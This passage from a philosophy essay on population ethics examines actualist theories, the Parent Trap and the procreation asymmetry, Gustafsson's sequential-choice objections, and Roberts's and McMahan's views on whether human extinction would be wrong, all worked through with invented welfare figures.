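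Weak actualism therefore permits only the cure. Strong actualism gives the same verdict on whichever option Wilma actually chooses, but it implies that if she stays childless, she ought to have had Pebbles without the cure, and so a miserable child. On hardline actualism, a childless Wilma would have done wrong whatever she chose, because having Pebbles without the cure is best in the childless row but not in its own. Hierarchical actualism then ranks the options by regret, which is 2 for staying childless, 1 for having Pebbles without the cure and 0 for the cure, so it requires the cure.

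On all four theories, Wilma can avoid acting wrongly only by giving up 8 units of well-being to create a happy person. Campbell and Kaczmarek call this the Parent Trap. They think it disqualifies these theories as explanations of the procreation asymmetry, because if people needn't create happy children in general, Wilma surely needn't create one when it would leave her so much worse off. They propose a principle called Permissible, on which it must be permissible for Wilma to stay childless if it would be wrong for her to have a miserable child. Cohen's rule for undecided people satisfies this principle. Wilma falls short of her best life by 2 if she stays childless, while the total shortfall is 11 if she has Pebbles without the cure and 10 with it.

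The trap doesn't depend on these exact numbers. Campbell and Kaczmarek say that it arises whenever the child gains more from the better upbringing than the parent loses by providing it. Compared with having Pebbles without the cure, Pebbles gains 11 from it and Wilma loses 10. But the trap also requires the child's happiness to be at least as great as the parent's sacrifice compared with staying childless. Here Pebbles's happiness is 10 and Wilma's sacrifice is 8. Otherwise staying childless would be better than the cure even when Pebbles counts, and Wilma would do wrong whatever she chose on every theory except hierarchical actualism.

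The child doesn't have to be miserable, either. Campbell and Kaczmarek describe a couple in a developing country who would be happier raising a child than staying childless. They could also send the child to distant relatives in a rich country, where it would do better, but they would miss it dearly. If the child would gain more than the couple would lose, these theories require them to have the child and send it away.

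### Adding plunder to the infertility pill

Now suppose that the generation with the infertility pill could also plunder the planet. People would go on having children, who would support them in old age, but they would use up nearly everything the children needed. Each existing person would have 12 and each later person −1, to use invented figures. The remaining option is to refuse the pill and preserve the planet, which gives existing people 8 and later people 10, as before. If the two groups are the same size and the same later people would exist either way, the totals are:

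| | Take the pill | Plunder | Preserve |
|---|---|---|---|
| If people take the pill | 10 | 12 | 8 |
| If people plunder | 10 | 11 | 18 |
| If people preserve | 10 | 11 | 18 |

Taking the pill is now wrong even if everyone takes it, because existing people would have done better by plundering. Plundering is wrong too, because preserving would have been better for the people who exist if they plunder. Only preserving is permissible for those who choose it, on all four theories. The verdict on extinction therefore depends on what else people could have done:

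| Options available | Permissible if chosen |
|---|---|
| Take the pill, preserve | Either |
| Take the pill, plunder | Plunder |
| Plunder, preserve | Preserve |
| All three | Preserve |

A new option can make an old one wrong, which isn't strange in itself. Someone who can save only one of two drowning children does nothing wrong by saving one, but if a boat arrives that lets her easily save both, she should. Spencer discusses a principle, adapted from Amartya Sen, that fits this example: an option that is permissible if chosen remains so when some of the other options are unavailable. Actualism satisfies this principle, since taking the pill becomes impermissible only when an option is added.

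Using the boat becomes the right thing to do, whereas plundering is never right if preserving is possible. Preserving was possible from the start, and that didn't make taking the pill wrong. Taking the pill becomes wrong only because people could also plunder, which they shouldn't do.

Removing the opportunity to plunder can therefore restore the permission. Suppose plundering requires fuel reserves that people could seal off for good. After that, only the pill and preservation would remain, and taking the pill would be permissible for those who took it. Sealing the reserves in order to take the pill would still be wrong, because existing people would end up with 10 instead of 12. But if a landslide sealed the reserves first, a generation that took the pill would do nothing wrong.

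Campbell and Kaczmarek consider a related difficulty for their own principle. Suppose that Wilma could stay childless only by first destroying the cure. She would then have to choose between having no child and having a miserable one, and some theories, including the four actualist ones, would require her to have the child, by 11 to 10. Even if staying childless was permissible at the outset, she had no permissible way to do it. Campbell and Kaczmarek accept that this may be a problem for theories that combine these verdicts, and suggest that defenders of the asymmetry should either deny that the result is incoherent or give up one of the verdicts.

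### Whether Wilma may put herself first

An actualist might reply that Wilma may stay childless for a different reason, namely that people are allowed to give extra weight to their own well-being. Campbell and Kaczmarek answer that strong actualism does not allow this, because it requires people to maximize the well-being of actual people. They also change the example so that the person deciding whether to create Pebbles is unrelated to Wilma and gains or loses nothing either way. Wilma's well-being would still be 10, 12 or 2. Declining to create Pebbles at Wilma's expense seems just as permissible, although the person deciding is no longer favouring their own well-being.

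The reply has another weakness. Staying childless is wrong on these theories because Wilma would have had a well-being of 12 with a miserable child, and giving her well-being extra weight only makes the loss from staying childless count for more. She needs permission to pass up a benefit to herself. Common sense allows that, but it wouldn't help the unrelated person, who would be passing up a benefit to Wilma.

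The last generation is in a similar position, since whoever decides against plundering gives up other people's gains as well as their own. Existing people could perhaps all agree to give up the extra 2 units, and then nobody could complain of losing them. But their agreement makes no difference under a theory that only adds up well-being.

### Two versions that let Wilma stay childless

Campbell and Kaczmarek try to escape the trap with two new completions of stable actualism, which differ from Spencer's only in what they permit when no option stably maximizes value.

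No Dilemmas Actualism permits everything in that situation. If Wilma stays childless, no option stably maximizes value, so she has done nothing wrong. But having Pebbles without the cure is then permissible too, even though it would have been wrong if Wilma had done it. This brings back the self-defeating permission that stable actualism was meant to remove.

No Regrets Actualism is more selective. One option defeats another if, in the other's row, the first is best and the other isn't. When no option stably maximizes value, people may choose an option only if it is defeated by one that is itself defeated. Having Pebbles without the cure defeats staying childless, and taking the cure defeats having Pebbles without it. Wilma may therefore stay childless. The idea is that she needn't give up childlessness for an outcome that morality wouldn't let her bring about. Campbell and Kaczmarek compare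 her to a passenger who shouldn't have to board a train that doesn't stop where she wants to get off.

Both theories fail in a case called Easy Moral Choice. Wilma can stay childless and have a welfare of 10, or have 11 by creating a child whose welfare is −1,000. If she stays childless, having the child would have been better for her. If she has the child, the total is −989, and staying childless would have been far better. Neither option stably maximizes value, so No Dilemmas Actualism permits both. No Regrets Actualism also permits both, because each option defeats the other. Both theories therefore permit Wilma to create a person with a hellish life to gain one unit of welfare for herself, and they would still permit it if the child's life were a thousand times worse.

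Campbell and Kaczmarek also use Easy Moral Choice to answer a reviewer who suggested that Wilma shouldn't let obligations she might have had to somebody who never exists stop her from benefiting actual people. They reply that only an actualist would accept this, and that the case makes it hard to believe. If Wilma stays childless, she passes up a unit for the only actual person because of what would have happened to a child who never exists, and she is plainly right to do so.

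Neither theory is much use to someone worried about extinction. The changes that permit Wilma to stay childless also permit a generation to end humanity. Both theories permit the last generation to take the pill when it could have plundered, because no option stably maximizes value if chosen. On the uninhabitable planet, both also permit people to go on creating miserable descendants.

### Addition Plus

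Roberts (2017), in *Modal Ethics*, argues against both strong and weak actualism with another three-option case, Addition Plus. In one outcome, an original group has 10 each and nobody else exists. In another, the original group has 11 each and an additional group has 1 each. In the third, everyone in both groups has 6.

Roberts first considers a choice between only the first two outcomes. Creating nobody then looks wrong, because the original group would have been better off at 11 and the additional people's lives would have been worth living. But once the equal outcome is available, giving the additional people only 1 looks objectionable, since they could have had 6 without, in her view, making the others unduly worse off. She thinks it may then be permissible to create nobody. On both strong and weak actualism, however, creating nobody is wrong whether or not the equal outcome is available,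 because the original group would have had 11.

Roberts defends the view that a loss matters morally only in an outcome where the person who suffers it exists. The additional people lose nothing that matters if nobody creates them, but if they exist at 1 when they could have had 6, their loss of 5 matters. What would have happened to them can therefore affect what the original group may do, even if they never exist. Roberts accepts that adding an option can change how two outcomes compare. She argues that this is consistent because a world includes facts about what people are able to do in it, so after the option is added we are no longer comparing the same two worlds.

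With her figures and groups of equal size, Addition Plus falls on the border of the Parent Trap, because the equal and unequal outcomes both total 12. If the additional group is larger than the original one, the equal outcome has the higher total and the case falls inside the trap. This would normally happen in a choice about extinction, because later generations would greatly outnumber existing people.

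Spencer replies to an earlier version of the case in which everyone has 5 in the equal outcome. He notes that the case depends partly on the value of equality, which he has set aside. He adds that if the equal outcome is better for the people who exist in each of the outcomes containing the additional group, hierarchical actualism makes the equal outcome obligatory whatever people choose.

That is correct, but it doesn't answer Roberts's version of the objection in *Modal Ethics*, where she denies that anyone is obligated to create the additional people. Spencer's theory would require the original group to drop from 10 to 5 in order to create them, which is another instance of the Parent Trap.

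### Whether other theories avoid the problem

An actualist can fairly point out that rival explanations of the asymmetry also give strange results when options are added. *Improving Lives and Avoiding Harm* (Campbell and Kaczmarek 2026) discusses a case from Jacob Ross in which Anne can exist alone at welfare level 1, or she and Bob can both exist at 10. A rule of minimizing total harm requires the second outcome. But suppose a third option would give Bob 1,000 and Anne −2,000. Bob's 10 is now 990 short of his best possible life, so the rule requires leaving him out and giving Anne only 1. Adding an atrocious option that nobody should choose has made it wrong to create a happy person, the reverse of Wilma's case, where adding a wrong option makes creating one obligatory.

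More sophisticated theories have related problems. On Joe Horton's view, an act is permissible if nobody can reasonably object to it. Thornley shows in *The Procreation Asymmetry, Improvable-Life Avoidance, and Impairable-Life Acceptance* that this view permits creating Amy alone at welfare level 1 but forbids creating Amy and Bobby at 49 each, if people could instead create Bobby alone at 100.

Campbell and Kaczmarek prove, more generally, that every theory on which harmless acts are permissible has at least one of four implications: moral dilemmas, permission to cause unlimited harm, permission to create only miserable people when one could create only happy ones, or a requirement to make someone even worse off to avoid giving her a life that could have been better.

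So sensitivity to extra options isn't a defect unique to actualism. But the Parent Trap is particularly awkward for actualists who want to explain why people needn't have children, because it implies a duty to create happy people. Another case in *Improving Lives and Avoiding Harm* shows this clearly, although Campbell and Kaczmarek don't apply it to actualism. Georgia can exist alone with a welfare of 100, have 101 while Hank exists at −1,000, or have 100 while Irving exists at 1,000. All four actualist theories imply that creating Irving is the only way to avoid wrongdoing. If creating Hank were impossible, creating nobody would be permissible.

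### A prohibition that ignores the future

The trap lets actualists object to some choices to end humanity. A generation with the means to end humanity comfortably may well have some way of enriching itself at its successors' expense. If it does, ending humanity would be wrong even if the generation chose it. This holds only if plundering would be better than ending humanity for existing and soon-to-be-born people taken together. In the earlier example of Ann, Ben and Cleo, spending would have given Ann 1 more unit than ending humanity but Ben 3 fewer, so End remained permissible if people chose it.

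Taking the pill is wrong only because each existing person misses 2 units that plundering would have provided. The lives that extinction prevents play no part in the prohibition, however many there would have been. If plundering gave existing people only 9.99 units each, taking the pill would be permissible again. On strong actualism, a generation that takes the pill should instead have created miserable successors for its own benefit.

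The Identity Problem makes things worse, because the people born after plundering would probably never have existed if the planet had been preserved. If a generation plunders, the people who then exist have a total of 11 on the figures above. The same people would have had 10 if the generation had taken the pill and 8 if it had preserved the planet, so plundering is now permissible for those who do it. Taking the pill is still wrong, since existing people do better by plundering. All four theories, and both of Campbell and Kaczmarek's new versions, would therefore forbid a generation from ending humanity but allow it to create successors whose lives were worse than nothing.

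## How a series of actualist choices can be worse for everyone it counts

The generation that could plunder the planet had to choose among three options at once. More realistically, people would first choose between taking the infertility pill and having children, and only later decide how much to leave the children. Once the children are alive and count, preserving the planet is right by 18 to 11 on the earlier figures. A generation that expects to act rightly later can therefore expect only 8 each from having children, compared with 10 each from taking the pill. Taking the pill is then permissible again for those who take it, even though they could still have plundered the planet.

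But if they take it, only existing people count, and each of them could have had 12 by having children and then plundering. Gustafsson used this pattern to argue against counting only actual people.

### Stopping at three

In his Case One, an agent first decides whether to stop or continue. If she stops, Alice is the only person who ever exists. If she continues, Bob will exist too, and the agent then chooses between what we can call sharing and favouring Alice.

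| | Alice | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | 3 | never exists |
| Continue, then share | 2 | 5 |
| Continue, then favour Alice | 4 | 1 |

When she makes the first choice, the agent can't control what she would choose later, but she knows that she would share. She decides by backward induction, which means predicting the later choice and using the prediction to assess the earlier one:

1. If she continued, Alice and Bob would both exist whatever she did next, so both would count. Sharing gives a total of 7 and favouring Alice gives 5, so she ought to share.
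2. In fact she stops, so only Alice counts at the first choice. Alice has 3, and would have had 2 if the agent had continued and then shared. So the agent ought to stop.

The agent does what strong actualism requires, yet Alice could have had 4. Gustafsson points out that, on this view, Bob's interests don't count against the plan that would have given Alice 4, because the agent doesn't in fact continue and so Bob never exists.

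Strong actualism therefore violates a principle called Weak Sequential Status-Confined Pareto. Suppose an available series of choices leads to an outcome that is better than another for everyone whose interests matter. Then, according to the principle, it can't be true that the agent ought to make every choice in a series that leads to the worse outcome.

If the agent could pick any of the three outcomes directly, the case would show only the normative variance familiar from single choices. An agent who stopped ought to have favoured Alice, and an agent who did anything else ought to share. This is also the Parent Trap, because sharing is the only option that is permissible if chosen. Splitting the decision in two lets the agent avoid the trap, because stopping is now permissible if she stops. There is still no obligation to stop that holds whatever she does, because if she continued, Bob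 would count, and continuing would be right by 7 to 3. But favouring Alice, the only way to reach 4, is wrong whether she stops or continues.

A better-known argument about repeated choices doesn't work against actualism. Shah (2022), in *Person-affecting intuitions can often be money pumped*, considers someone who wants to make people happy but is neutral about making happy people. This person accepts a cent to let Alice come into existence, pays a dollar to make her happier, and then accepts another cent for a world in which she never exists. They end up in the original world, 98 cents poorer. Thornley pointed out in the comments below Shah's post that actualists may refuse the last trade, because if they do, Alice will actually exist and her welfare will matter. In Gustafsson's case, the same willingness to count Bob once he is going to exist causes the problem.

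Presentists and necessitarians have the same problem in Case One if Bob is already alive at the second choice, because they too would ignore him at first and count him later. A total utilitarian counts him throughout and so never changes the basis of comparison.

### Doing without the arithmetic

The argument doesn't depend on adding up well-being. If the agent shares, Alice has 2 and Bob has 5. If their positions were swapped, Alice would have 5 and Bob 2, which is better for both than the 4 and 1 they get if the agent favours Alice. So anyone who thinks that swapping two people who count makes no moral difference should agree that sharing is better. Gustafsson calls this principle Weak Anonymous Status-Confined Pareto. It is compatible with some less utilitarian views, such as giving priority to the worse off, so actualists can't avoid the argument by adopting that view.

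The agent could avoid this outcome by being partial to Alice. If her well-being counted three times as much as Bob's even after he existed, favouring her would be right, by a weighted total of 13 to 11. The agent could then continue and give Alice 4. But strong actualism, as usually understood, has no such weighting.

### The same person, worse off

An actualist may still think Case One is unfair, because Bob also exists in the outcome where Alice has 4. Gustafsson answers this objection with Case Two, in which the agent can continue without bringing Bob into existence.

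| | Alice | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | 2 | never exists |
| Continue, then create Bob | 1 | 7 |
| Continue, then leave Bob out | 3 | never exists |

The agent knows that if she continued, she would create Bob. He would then be actual, so creating him would be right, with a total of 8 against 3 for leaving him out. But continuing would then leave Alice with 1, so the agent ought to stop, and Alice ends up alone with 2. Alice could have been alone with 3 if the agent had continued and not created Bob. The average version of actualism has the same result, since creating Bob would give an average of 4 against 3 for leaving him out.

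Here actualism violates Weak Sequential Fixed-Population Pareto, the earlier principle restricted to outcomes containing exactly the same people. One outcome is better than the other for everyone who exists in either, so the violation doesn't depend on a disputed view about who counts.

Case Two depends more than Case One on what the agent would do. If she would leave Bob out after continuing, he wouldn't be actual at the second choice, and leaving him out would be right by 3 to 1. She could then continue, secure 3 for Alice, and act rightly at both steps. This isn't possible in Case One, because Bob exists whichever option she takes at the second choice.

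An actualist can correctly say that actualism doesn't compel anyone to have the unfortunate disposition of the agent in Case Two, but this is a weak defence. Because the agent would create Bob, actualism implies that creating him would be her duty, so the theory gives her no reason to regard her disposition as a fault. Alice loses a unit of well-being because the agent can predict that she herself would do what actualism requires.

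### Aiming at the best plan instead

Backward induction is actualist in the other sense of the word, illustrated by the case of Professor Procrastinate. Gustafsson thinks backward induction suits a theory that counts only actual people, but he also tries possibilism, which tells the agent to start on the best plan available to her even if she wouldn't stick to it.

In Case One, this changes the advice but doesn't remove the problem. The agent in fact stops, so only Alice counts at the first choice. The best available plan for Alice gives her 4, so the agent ought to continue. But once the agent had continued, Bob would count too, and the agent ought to share. If the agent made both choices, Alice would get 2, which is less than the 3 she gets when the agent stops. The two choices together would therefore be worse for the only person who in fact counts.

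Under possibilism, the agent in Case Two ought to continue and then create Bob. Alice is then worse off than if the agent had stopped, but the two outcomes contain different people, so the agent doesn't violate the fixed-population principle. Gustafsson needs a third case, with up to three choices, to show that possibilism can violate it.

| | Alice | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Stop at once | 1 | never exists |
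| Continue once, then stop | 2 | −8 |
| Continue twice, then create Bob | −2 | −2 |
| Continue twice, then leave Bob out | −1 | never exists |

The agent in fact stops at once, but if she had continued, she would have continued again and then created Bob. At the first choice only Alice counts, and the best plan for Alice is to continue once and then stop, so the agent ought to continue. At either of the later choices Bob would be actual and his misery would count. The totals would be −6 for stopping at the second choice, −4 for continuing and creating Bob, and −1 for continuing and leaving him out, so she ought to continue again and leave him out. On the possibilist version each of these choices is right, but together they leave Alice with a welfare of −1, when stopping at once would have given her 1, also without creating Bob.

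One could object that the agent breaks the possibilist rule anyway by stopping, so we can't blame the rule for the outcome. Gustafsson replies that she would break it at some point whatever she did. If she continued once and then stopped, for instance, Bob would exist in misery, and she ought to have gone on so that he never existed. If she did that, Bob would no longer count, and she ought to have stopped at the second choice for Alice's sake. She can act rightly at each choice, but every complete series of choices includes a wrong one.

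### Waiting while a new generation is born

Case One may look too artificial to matter outside philosophy, but its structure appears whenever people consider postponing something dangerous and new people will be born in the meantime. Suppose that a treatment could stop ageing. It would have to reach everyone at once, and it might kill them all. Research makes it safer, so people can use it now or wait, and if they wait ten years they will have to decide whether to use it then or wait another forty. With invented figures, the expected totals are:

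| | Chance of killing everyone | Existing people | People born in the first ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use it now | 40% | 60 | never exist |
| Use it after ten years | 20% | 80 | 240 |
| Use it after fifty years | 1% | 40 | 297 |

Existing people would do best with the ten-year delay. After fifty years the treatment would be very safe, but most of them would have died of old age. Suppose also that people would have no more children once the treatment had worked. We can ignore anyone born between the tenth year and the fiftieth, because they would only strengthen the case for waiting.

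After ten years the newcomers are alive and count. Waiting a further forty years is then better by 337 to 320, mainly because the newcomers are young and lose less by waiting. Existing people can foresee this, so they expect 40 if they agree to any delay and 60 if they use the treatment now. If they use it now, nobody else ever exists, so only they count and they ought to use it now. They accept a 40% chance of killing everyone, although waiting ten years would have halved that chance and, if the gains are spread evenly, been better for everyone who counts.

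The difficulty disappears if ten years of research brings the risk below about 16%. Using the treatment then would be right even with the newcomers counted, so existing people would have no reason to fear the delay. They could also safely wait if they expected their successors to ignore the newcomers. So an actualist's willingness to take a large risk today can depend on how conscientious people will be in ten years.

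*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2026), which discusses when to launch AI far more capable than people, describes a similar way for a delay to be extended repeatedly. If the people who influence the timing are always neither very old nor very sick, a new cohort may have its own reasons to wait each time the launch date arrives. Bostrom thinks competition would probably prevent this from continuing indefinitely, and he worries more about a single dominant actor or an international body with wide discretion. His concern is that the benefits might never arrive. In the ageing example, expecting an extension does harm earlier, because it makes even a short delay unattractive to the people who would have to begin it.

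### Binding oneself in advance

Existing people could try to solve their problem with a law that fixes the date of the treatment ten years ahead. In Case One, the agent could likewise resolve to favour Alice and refuse to reconsider. Philosophers call this resolute choice. Gustafsson (2021), in *Ex-Ante Prioritarianism Violates Sequential Ex-Ante Pareto*, examines it as a remedy for a similar problem with a different theory, on which a benefit matters more the worse someone's prospects are. That theory can also require a series of choices that makes everyone's prospects worse.

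One of Gustafsson's objections is that a resolute agent has to judge her options from some privileged moment, and any choice of moment seems arbitrary. The start of the example is just where the person describing it chose to begin. If each agent instead judges from the first choice she ever faced, the problem returns when different people make the earlier and later choices, which may well happen after a delay. Judging from the beginning of time would give everyone the same standpoint, but Gustafsson doubts that people who might never have lived had a well-defined expected well-being then.

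Actualists also face a problem peculiar to their view. If the agent in Case One binds herself to favour Alice, Bob will exist and his interests will count. Judged by the interests of both, she ought to have bound herself to share, by 7 to 5. Her commitment merges the two choices into one, which puts her back in the Parent Trap. Similarly, in the treatment case, a law that fixed the date at ten years would bring the newcomers into existence, and once they were actual, it would have been right to fix the date at fifty. Existing people can therefore enforce the plan that is best for them only by doing something that strong actualism condemns.

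A simpler defence is that the better plan was never available, since the agent wouldn't have followed it. Gustafsson rejects this defence in the earlier paper because the agent would abandon the plan only as a result of how she makes choices, which is what is being assessed. His answer is convincing when one person makes both choices. It is less convincing for the treatment, where others will have a say in ten years and existing people may have no way to bind them. Existing people are then in the same position as anyone who has to allow for what others will do, and the poor result is at least partly a failure of coordination.

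### Fixing the list at the start

An actualist might instead count the same people at every choice. On what Gustafsson calls Super-Strong Actualism, these are the people who exist in the actual world, and they are the ones who count even at choices the agent never reaches. If the agent stops in Case One, Bob wouldn't count even at the second choice, where she ought to favour Alice by 4 to 2.

He objects that nobody could apply the theory this way. If the agent reached the second choice, she would naturally take her world to be the actual one and would count Bob. Backward induction depends on how she would really apply the theory, so her forecast is the same as before. He adds that a fixed list can also lead to bad verdicts. If Alice got 2 at the second choice whatever the agent did, a list containing only Alice would permit the agent to give Bob 1 when she could have given him 5 without making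 anyone worse off.

Existing people could at least draw up a list of everyone alive today and apply it in ten years, when they would prefer immediate treatment to a further wait by 80 to 40. This would keep their choices consistent, but only by ignoring the newcomers, who by then would be children with most of their lives ahead of them and a one-in-five chance of dying from the treatment. It would also no longer be actualism, because it would exclude actual people for being born after the list was made.

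### Denying the principle

The most promising reply is to accept that the agent should stop at 3 and deny that this is wrong. In the comments below Shah's post, MichaelStJules gives an example with the same structure as Case One. Someone would rather be a mediocre parent than have no child, but would rather have no child than do the hard work of being a good parent. If she had a child, she ought to be a good parent, so she has no child. She gives up the outcome she likes best, but nobody else is worse off, and MichaelStJules thinks this is entirely her own business. He was replying to Ben Millwood, who found it unreasonable for an ethical system to frustrate its own future choices but admitted he had little argument for this beyond incredulity.

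The example is persuasive because being a mediocre parent would have been wrong. On this reply, people haven't chosen badly just because they missed a better outcome that they could have reached only by acting wrongly. An actualist can say this without counting anyone who never exists, since she needs to claim only that if there were a child, neglecting it would be wrong. The reply also handles the pill and plunder, because it would be strange to criticize the last generation on the grounds that its members could have had 12 each by raising miserable children.

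Wu's *Aggregation and Reductio* gives more general reasons to distrust principles that connect single choices with series of them. In one case, someone has no preference between coffee and tea, even if one comes with a dollar. On Monday she may choose tea over coffee with a dollar, and on Tuesday she may choose coffee over tea with a dollar. Each choice is permissible, but she ends up with one of each drink and two dollars less than she could have had. In another case, a person ought to accept one more second of great pain whenever it would spare a hundred others an hour of such pain, but it doesn't follow that she ought to accept decades of pain, one second at a time.

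These cases count against principles stronger than Gustafsson's. The tea drinker was allowed, but never required, to lose the money, whereas the agent in Case One is required to stop. The person in pain is required to make each sacrifice, but other people gain from it. In Case One, nobody who counts gains from the agent's choices. It is harder to accept that a theory could impose a series of duties that harms everyone it counts and benefits none of them.

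The treatment for ageing shows the drawback of accepting this. Waiting ten years would give existing people 80 instead of 60, halve the risk of extinction, and give the newcomers lives well worth living. Even a total utilitarian would prefer waiting ten years to using the treatment now, by 320 to 60. Yet an actualist who denies the principle has to say that existing people are right to use the treatment now, because if they waited ten years, it would then be wrong not to wait another forty.

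## Whether counting merely possible people would make extinction wrong

Strong actualism permits the people in the ageing example to run a 40% risk of extinction because anyone who would have been born during a delay never exists and so never counts. The obvious remedy is to count people whether or not they ever exist. McMahan thinks this helps explain why human extinction would be so bad. Roberts also counts everyone, but her view is close to neutral about extinction, and in some cases her principles require extinction.

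### The missing step in McMahan's explanation

Roberts reconstructs McMahan's reasoning from the infertility pill. McMahan considers extinction "the worst of all practically possible events, or outcomes", and he thinks it would be bad if everyone took the pill. But the pill benefits each existing person, so whatever makes everyone taking it bad must concern the people who could have had good lives. McMahan concludes that merely possible people matter for their own sakes, even in a world where they never exist, so actualism is false. He adds that someone who comes into existence with a good life receives a benefit, which she goes without if she never exists.

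Roberts accepts all of this but argues that, to condemn extinction, McMahan must also claim that a loss counts against a world whether or not the person who bears it ever exists there. We can believe that someone matters as much as anyone else without believing that all her losses matter.

Roberts relies instead on the loss distinction thesis, the view behind her verdict on Addition Plus. According to this thesis, a loss counts against a world only if the person who suffers it exists there. She calls the losses it excludes existential losses. An example is the loss to a child who would have been happy but is never created. The thesis rests on her broader existence condition, that one world is worse than another, and the choice that produces it is wrong, only if somebody in the worse world would have been better off in some other available world.

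Roberts's view differs from actualism, though the two may sound alike. Roberts asks whether a person exists in the world being evaluated, whereas an actualist asks whether she exists in the actual world and, if she doesn't, ignores her in every world. On Roberts's view, the suffering of a miserable person therefore counts against any world that contains her, and creating her is wrong whether or not anybody does it.

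Bykvist (2024), in a review of Roberts's *The Existence Puzzles*, questions her talk of existential losses. Roberts says that a person has zero well-being where she doesn't exist, much as a kitchen without sugar contains zero sugar. Bykvist replies that losing well-being ordinarily means having a lower level than one would otherwise have had, and a person who never exists has no level. McMahan can avoid this difficulty because he denies that never existing is worse for anyone and speaks only of a benefit that the person doesn't receive.

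### Neutral about extinction, on one condition

Suppose existing people have a wellbeing of 10 each whether or not humanity continues, and an equal number of future people would also have 10, the best life available to them. On Roberts's view, if humanity dies out, existing people lose nothing and the future people's loss doesn't count. If humanity continues, nobody loses anything. The two outcomes are therefore equally good on this view, so people may choose either, regardless of which they actually choose. Strong actualism, by contrast, permits extinction in this case only if people do die out.

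Roberts calls her position restricted neutrality. In its strictest form, it applies only if no available world would be even better for any of the additional people. She needs this condition to answer Broome's objection that adding a happy life and adding an even happier one can't both leave the world exactly as good as before. As Bykvist explains, giving someone the best life available is, on Roberts's principles, exactly as good as never creating that person, because no one suffers a loss that counts in either case. Giving the same person a less happy life must therefore be worse than never creating them.

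The same reasoning applies to humanity. If future people would have 10 but could have had 15 without making anyone worse off, a future in which they have 10 is worse than extinction. People who want humanity to continue may still choose the future with 15. But hardly any generation gives its successors the best lives it could, so under the strict condition almost every realistic future would be worse than extinction. Roberts suggests a looser condition, on which a better alternative matters only if it isn't morally out of bounds. For example, if existing people could secure 15 for their successors only by ruining their own lives, that alternative might not count against a future with 10. How neutral her view is about real futures depends on which alternatives are out of bounds.

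Roberts's neutrality also ends as soon as existing people have something to gain. Bykvist imagines that every future person would live in bliss, but that one existing person, Grumpy, would be very slightly worse off if humanity continued, while nobody else alive would notice any difference. Under what Roberts calls the Pareto reduction principle, adding people to a world makes it worse if doing so harms at least one person and the original world is worse for nobody who exists there. Continuing harms Grumpy, and extinction is worse for nobody who exists if humanity dies out. On her view, extinction is therefore better, and people ought to allow it. Bykvist considers this an unwelcome result that conflicts with widely shared intuitions, which Roberts wants to respect as far as she can.

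The principle gives the same verdict on the infertility pill, which benefits every existing person. With groups of equal size, the views compare as follows:

| View | Existing people gain nothing from extinction | Existing people gain 2 each from the pill |
|---|---|---|
| Strong actualism | May die out only if they do; may always continue | Must do whichever they do |
| Roberts's principles | May do either | Must take the pill |
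| Total view | Must continue | Must refuse the pill |

So replacing strong actualism with Roberts's principles removes the normative variance, but they imply that a generation that refuses the pill does wrong. Thornley reports a similar example from a referee, in which there will be no future generations unless I scratch my finger. On the hard views that Thomas distinguishes, I must not scratch it, and on the soft views I merely don't have to. A strong actualist can at least say that if I scratch my finger, I was required to.

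### The parity argument

McMahan's explanation would be complete if he could show that failing to create happy people makes things worse. One of his arguments starts from the judgement, shared by nearly everyone, that it is wrong to create a miserable child. The reason seems to be that the life would be bad for the child. A happy child's life would matter just as much to that child, so by the same reasoning its happiness should count in favour of creating it.

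Roberts agrees that the two children matter equally and that both have a great deal at stake. On her thesis, however, the miserable child's loss counts against the world where it occurs because the child exists there, while the happy child's loss doesn't count against any world because it occurs only where the child never exists. McMahan would beg the question if he assumed that this difference is irrelevant.

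That is a fair reply to an argument from parity, but the thesis treats losses and gains differently in a way that needs defending. If nobody creates the miserable child, Roberts counts this as a gain for the child, even though the child then never exists. She explains that a gain counts when it reverses a loss that counts. A rule that ignored gains to people who never exist would imply that nobody could be better off never having existed, which she thinks is clearly false. This is a good reason to count such gains, but it doesn't explain why we should ignore losses to people who never exist. Anyone who doubts the procreation asymmetry will probably doubt the thesis for the same reasons.

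### A planet where some lives go badly

McMahan's other argument concerns a distant planet that we could populate with an enormous number of people. Most of them would have good lives, but it is statistically certain that a much smaller number would be miserable. Roberts assigns each happy person a wellbeing of 10 and each miserable person −10. If misery counts against populating the planet and happiness doesn't count in favour, nothing offsets the misery, and we seem required to leave the planet empty.

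Any long human future will contain some miserable people as well as happy ones, which seriously threatens neutrality about extinction. McMahan warns that unless good lives can offset bad ones, the balance of reasons may favour ending humanity. He thinks we ought to populate the planet. Roberts denies that we have to, but she finds it hard to believe that doing so would be wrong.

Her solution is to consider what each possible person could expect before anyone makes the choice. If, to use an invented ratio, nine lives in ten would go well, each person would have a 90% chance of a well-being of 10 and a 10% chance of −10, for an expected well-being of 8. Roberts compares this to a parent whose child will have zero well-being unless the parent takes a gamble, which would very probably give the child a much better life but might leave it miserable. The parent may gamble for the child's sake,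 even if it turns out badly. We may likewise populate the planet, because the gamble is worth taking for each person. We may also leave the planet empty, since nobody is required to create people.

On this account the happy people don't compensate for the miserable ones, so Roberts still ranks the populated planet below the empty one. She therefore permits a choice that is practically certain to produce the worse world. She accepts this because she thinks that once probabilities are involved, the permissibility of a choice often doesn't match the value of its outcome.

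The solution works only while nobody knows whose lives will be bad. Suppose we knew that everyone conceived at one of the planet's two settlements would be miserable, and we couldn't found one settlement without the other. The prospect for those people would be −10, so they would have no gamble worth taking. Roberts's justification would then fail, and the happiness of people at the other settlement couldn't replace it. Thomas's clinic example raised a similar difficulty, because rule B's verdict depended on how we described the people who might exist. It would be strange if the permissibility of continuing the human race depended on how well we could predict which of our descendants would be unlucky.

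### Giving created happiness some weight

The direct way to condemn extinction is to treat the happiness of people we could create as a reason to create them. McMahan (2024), in *Thou Shalt Not Create; But If Thou Dost, Thou Shalt Kill?*, does this without claiming that the reason is as strong as our other reasons. He calls a benefit comparative if it makes someone better off than she would otherwise have been, and noncomparative if she receives it by coming into existence. He draws the same distinction between harms, and for benefits and harms of equal size he ranks our reasons from strongest to weakest:

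1. Not to inflict a comparative harm
2. Not to inflict a noncomparative harm
3. To confer a comparative benefit
4. To confer a noncomparative benefit

Chappell's hybrid view similarly gives extra weight to people who exist anyway. Both philosophers can therefore say that 10 units for an existing person matter more than a new life worth 10, without having to say that those units matter more than any number of new lives.

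With so many possible people, even a very weak reason to create happy people is enough to make taking the pill wrong. If about eight billion people are alive now and refusing the pill would lead to the hundred quadrillion lives of Thornley's Good Future, refusing is better as long as created happiness counts for more than about a sixty-millionth as much as other happiness.

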